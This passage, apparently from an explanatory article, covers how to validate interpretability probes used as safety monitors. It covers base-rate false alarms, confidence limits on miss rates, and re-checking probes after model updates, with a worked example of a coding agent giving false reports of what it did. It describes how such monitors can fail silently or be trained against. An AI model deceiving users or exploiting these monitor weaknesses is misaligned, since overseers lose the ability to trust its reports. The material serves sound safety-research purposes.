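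**Repeatability.** Every claim needs a score that stays much the same when incidental choices change. Mechanistic Validity borrows a formula from psychological testing to estimate how many prompts this takes. If reliability is the share of variation in a score that reflects real differences rather than noise, multiplying the number of prompts by *n* changes a reliability of *r* to

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

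A measurement with a reliability of 0.6 on 50 prompts should reach 0.75 on 100 prompts and 0.9 on 300. The project cites 0.7 as a conventional minimum and 0.9 as enough to interpret small differences. These estimates assume that the noise comes from the choice of prompts. If it comes from the random seed used to train an SAE, more prompts will not help. Researchers also have to evaluate on prompts they did not use to find the feature or circuit, or the score will look more reliable than it is.

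**Comparison.** To compare two models, a developer needs to know that the measurement has the same zero point and the same scale in both. As a shortcut, Mechanistic Validity suggests measuring an untrained version of each model and reporting how far the trained model scores above it. This corrects for differences in zero point but not in scale.

Suppose a sycophancy score is 0.2 + 0.5*a* in the old model and 0.2 + 0.3*a* in the new one, where *a* is the true amount of sycophancy. If *a* is 1 in both, the scores are 0.7 and 0.5. Subtracting the baseline of 0.2 gives 0.5 and 0.3, so sycophancy still seems to have fallen by 40% even though it has not changed. The developer could find the error by running both models on the same set of replies that people have already graded for flattery, and checking whether each step up in grade raises both scores by the same amount.

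**Cause.** Accurate detection is poor evidence for a causal claim. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) tracked probes during the training of models of several sizes, and from step 1,000 onwards the probes' AUROC was at least 0.990 at every size. But steering along the probes' directions had no effect in 43 of 48 conditions and was significantly harmful in four. The paper warns against using probe accuracy alone to claim in a safety case that a direction can control behaviour, because accuracy measures only whether information is readable.

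Researchers who do intervene can still reach false conclusions if they adjust the test as results come in. If an intervention has no effect, but they test for one at the 5% significance level after each fifth of the data and stop at the first significant result, their chance of a false positive is about 14%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes statistical methods that remain valid when researchers look at results repeatedly and choose their next tests based on what they see. These methods protect against chance findings, but not against misleading results from an intervention that damages the model in general or opens a pathway the model does not normally use.

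**Meaning.** In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested whether probes on an image classifier detect the concepts they are named after. For example, they trained a probe to detect horses and collected images without horses that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe to distinguish those images from other images without horses. Since none of its training images contained a horse, the second probe could learn only features that tend to accompany or resemble horses.

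Across 148 concepts, the standard probes were right 81% of the time and the second probes 74%. Guessing would give 50%, so the second probes achieved about three-quarters of the standard probes' gain over guessing without any examples of the concept. The average cosine similarity between the directions of the two kinds of probe was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the standard probes for "sink" and "toilet". An accuracy of 81% is therefore weak evidence that the standard probes had learned "horse". They may still have learned something about horses, because some of the shared features, such as the four legs that horses and cows both have, may be part of the concept.

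A safety team could run the same test on a deception probe. The team would collect honest replies that the probe had flagged, train a second probe to separate them from other honest replies, and test how well it detected lies. If the second probe did almost as well as the first, related cues such as role-play or hedging could explain most of the first probe's success.

Agreement between methods also supports a claim about meaning, but only if two methods' scores for the same concept agree more than one method's scores for different concepts do. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske made this point in 1959, and Mechanistic Validity applies it to neural networks. If a probe's deception score has a correlation of 0.3 with a verbalizer's deception score but 0.7 with the same probe method's role-play score, the deception score depends more on the method than on deception. Logs of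 the model's actions are a more independent check than a second tool that reads the same activations.

**Absence.** A low reading is evidence that a property is absent only if the measurement reliably rises when the property is present. To check this, a team needs cases where the property is known to be present in the model the claim is about, including forms of the behaviour that were not in the training data. The team also needs to rule out tool failures, such as the one in the Claude experiments where an SAE seemed to have no feature for awareness of a grader.

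### When the geometry has to be right

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest how much of the geometry a measurement has to recover for three tasks. Sorting inputs into two classes is possible even if the activations have been rotated, stretched, sheared or shifted, because a retrained linear probe would separate the classes equally well. Steering a model requires the right subspace for the concept, but not the right axes within it. Editing one piece of knowledge without disturbing others requires isolating the individual element. They present these requirements as proposals and ask what the weakest sufficient conditions for steering and editing are in practice.

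A measurement can support a detection claim without representing the concept accurately, as long as the gap between the two classes' scores persists under noise and on new data.

A comparison claim also requires the direction and scale to match between the two models. A developer can avoid this requirement by validating a separate detector for each model and comparing the detectors' error rates on confirmed cases.

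A causal claim requires the measured subspace to contain the information the model uses. The exact shape matters mainly for large edits, such as steering between distant personas.

Some claims about meaning are also claims about geometry. "This reply is halfway between honest and evasive" requires real intermediate states, and "this model is twice as suspicious" requires a scale with a meaningful zero. "Deception is a single direction" is also a geometric claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that probes trained on different datasets may find different directions within one larger subspace, each capturing only part of the concept. Someone can test whether a score rises when a model lies without knowing any of this geometry.

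Accurate geometry is least useful for supporting claims that a property is absent, because it describes only the directions that someone has measured. However detailed those measurements are, an absence claim also requires checking the other places where the property could appear.

### False alarms when the behaviour is rare

Suppose a detector catches 90% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive. A million conversations include 100 deceptive ones, of which the detector catches 90. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

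90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%.

More than 99 of every 100 alarms are false, even though the detector is good by the usual measure, AUROC. A detector that catches 90% of deceptive conversations and falsely flags 1% of honest ones has an AUROC of about 0.995, if the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width. AUROC does not account for how rare the behaviour is, so Mechanistic Validity recommends also reporting the base rate and a score based on precision, the share of alarms that are real.

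For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one honest conversation in 11,000. Adding a second check is usually more practical. If a second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would flag 81 of the 90 real cases and about 100 of the false alarms, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be real. But the same fiction or role-play may trigger false alarms in both detectors, which would make the improvement much smaller.

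A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. This one narrows a million conversations to 10,000 for people to review, and those include 90 of the 100 real cases. But an alarm alone is weak evidence that a model was deceptive, and the number of alarms is a poor estimate of the number of deceptive conversations.

### What a perfect record on 50 cases establishes

Now suppose a detector catches all 50 known cases of deception in a test. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in 50 independent cases is (1 − *m*)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when

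*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%.

With 95% confidence, the team can say only that the miss rate is below about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this limit. To bring the limit below 1%, the detector would need to catch all 299 cases in a test set of that size, and for 0.1% it would need to catch all 2,995 in a larger one.

This calculation is valid only if the test cases are independent and representative of the deployment. Test sets often contain many versions of a few scenarios. Suppose the 50 cases are ten versions each of five scenarios, and the detector catches either all ten versions of a scenario or none. The team then has only five independent results, and the miss rate for new scenarios could be as high as 45%. If the test includes only lies that researchers wrote, the figure is not reliable for lies that a model invents in pursuit of a goal.

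The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A team that gets no false alarms on 50 honest conversations can only rule out a rate above 6%, which is far too weak when false alarms greatly outnumber real cases even at a rate of 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.009%, the team would need about 33,000 honest conversations with no alarms. Honest conversations are much easier to collect than confirmed deception, so a team can usually measure the false alarm rate more precisely than the miss rate, on which an absence claim mainly depends.

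### Repeating the checks when the model changes

Further training can rotate a concept's direction, change its scale or move the information to another layer. A probe will still produce a number for every input, so it can fail without its output looking wrong. Barez and colleagues therefore include consistency between checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) among their measures of stability. *Lagged Coupling* is a warning that a finding can support one kind of claim but not another at the same checkpoint, so a developer has to repeat both the causal tests and the accuracy tests.

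Developers may not notice a drop in detection by watching the number of alarms. In the earlier example, a million conversations produced 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. If an update reduced detection from 90% to 50%, there would be 40 fewer real alarms. But the number of false alarms varies by about 100 from one million conversations to the next by chance, so the drop would be hard to notice in the total. To find it, the developer has to run known cases through the new model.

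Lee and Kondor list as an advantage of probes for safety monitoring that developers can easily fit a new one when the underlying model changes. Validating the new probe is harder, because labels from the old model may no longer apply. A prompt that made the old model lie might get an honest answer from the new one. SAEs and verbalizers take more resources to retrain, and developers also need to recheck their feature names and descriptions.

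*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) presents a method for making probes portable between models. It describes each activation by its relation to the activations for a fixed set of anchor prompts, instead of by its raw coordinates. A probe that used the angles between activations would still work after an update that only rotated the whole arrangement, but the angles would change if the update moved some concepts relative to others. The paper's tests cover trivia answers, safety monitoring and the correctness of maths solutions. A developer who moved a deception probe to a new model would still need known cases of deception in that model to validate it.

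A model with the same weights can produce slightly different activations on different hardware or software settings because of rounding. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examines how well probes withstand these differences. A developer can check by running the same inputs through the research and deployment systems and comparing the probe's scores, especially those near the threshold. New tools, new instructions or a different group of users can also change the inputs enough to require new tests.

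Training a model against a measurement can stop the measurement from tracking the behaviour, so a better score after such training is not by itself evidence of better behaviour.

### A low deception score

Suppose a developer says, "This model is not deceptive because its deception score is low," and the score comes from a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out examples from the probe's own dataset. That result supports a detection claim about similar examples, but the developer is claiming that the model is not deceptive (an absence claim) and that the score measures deception (a meaning claim).

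The developer would first have to narrow the claim, because nobody can collect a representative sample of every possible deception. One workable version would cover only false reports that a coding agent gives users about what it did. The developer can check those reports against logs, but can't tell from the logs whether the agent meant to mislead anyone.

Next, the developer would have to test what the score measures. The test set should include accurate and false reports of the same length and style, so that neither length nor style can explain a difference in scores. It should also include honest role-play and truthful admissions of ignorance. A second probe, trained on honest reports that the first one flagged, would show how far related cues alone could produce the same result. A probe that passed these tests could support a claim about false reports, but probably not one about an intention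 to deceive.

To support the absence claim, the developer needs about 300 independent cases in which this version of the model gave a false report. If the probe caught them all, its miss rate on cases of that kind would be below 1% with 95% confidence. This may be the hardest requirement to meet, because a model that rarely gives false reports will supply few examples. Researchers could train another model to give false reports, but they would then have to show that its activations are similar enough to the original model's.

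Suppose the developer meets this requirement, then runs the probe on 10,000 randomly chosen sessions from real use. At a false alarm rate of 1%, about 100 sessions would trigger an alarm, and people could check each one against the logs. If none contained a false report, the rate of false reports in real use would probably be below about 0.03% (3/10,000, divided by 0.99 to allow for misses). Each of the two limits has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. The developer should also check some sessions that the probe did not flag, since that is the only direct way to find misses in real use.

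The developer could then say that this version of the model probably gives false reports in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 coding sessions like those tested. At a million sessions a day, that limit would allow up to about 300 false reports a day. The claim would not cover deception outside coding or false reports that could not be detected from the logs. The developer would have good evidence that one kind of deception is rare, but not enough to say that the model is not deceptive.
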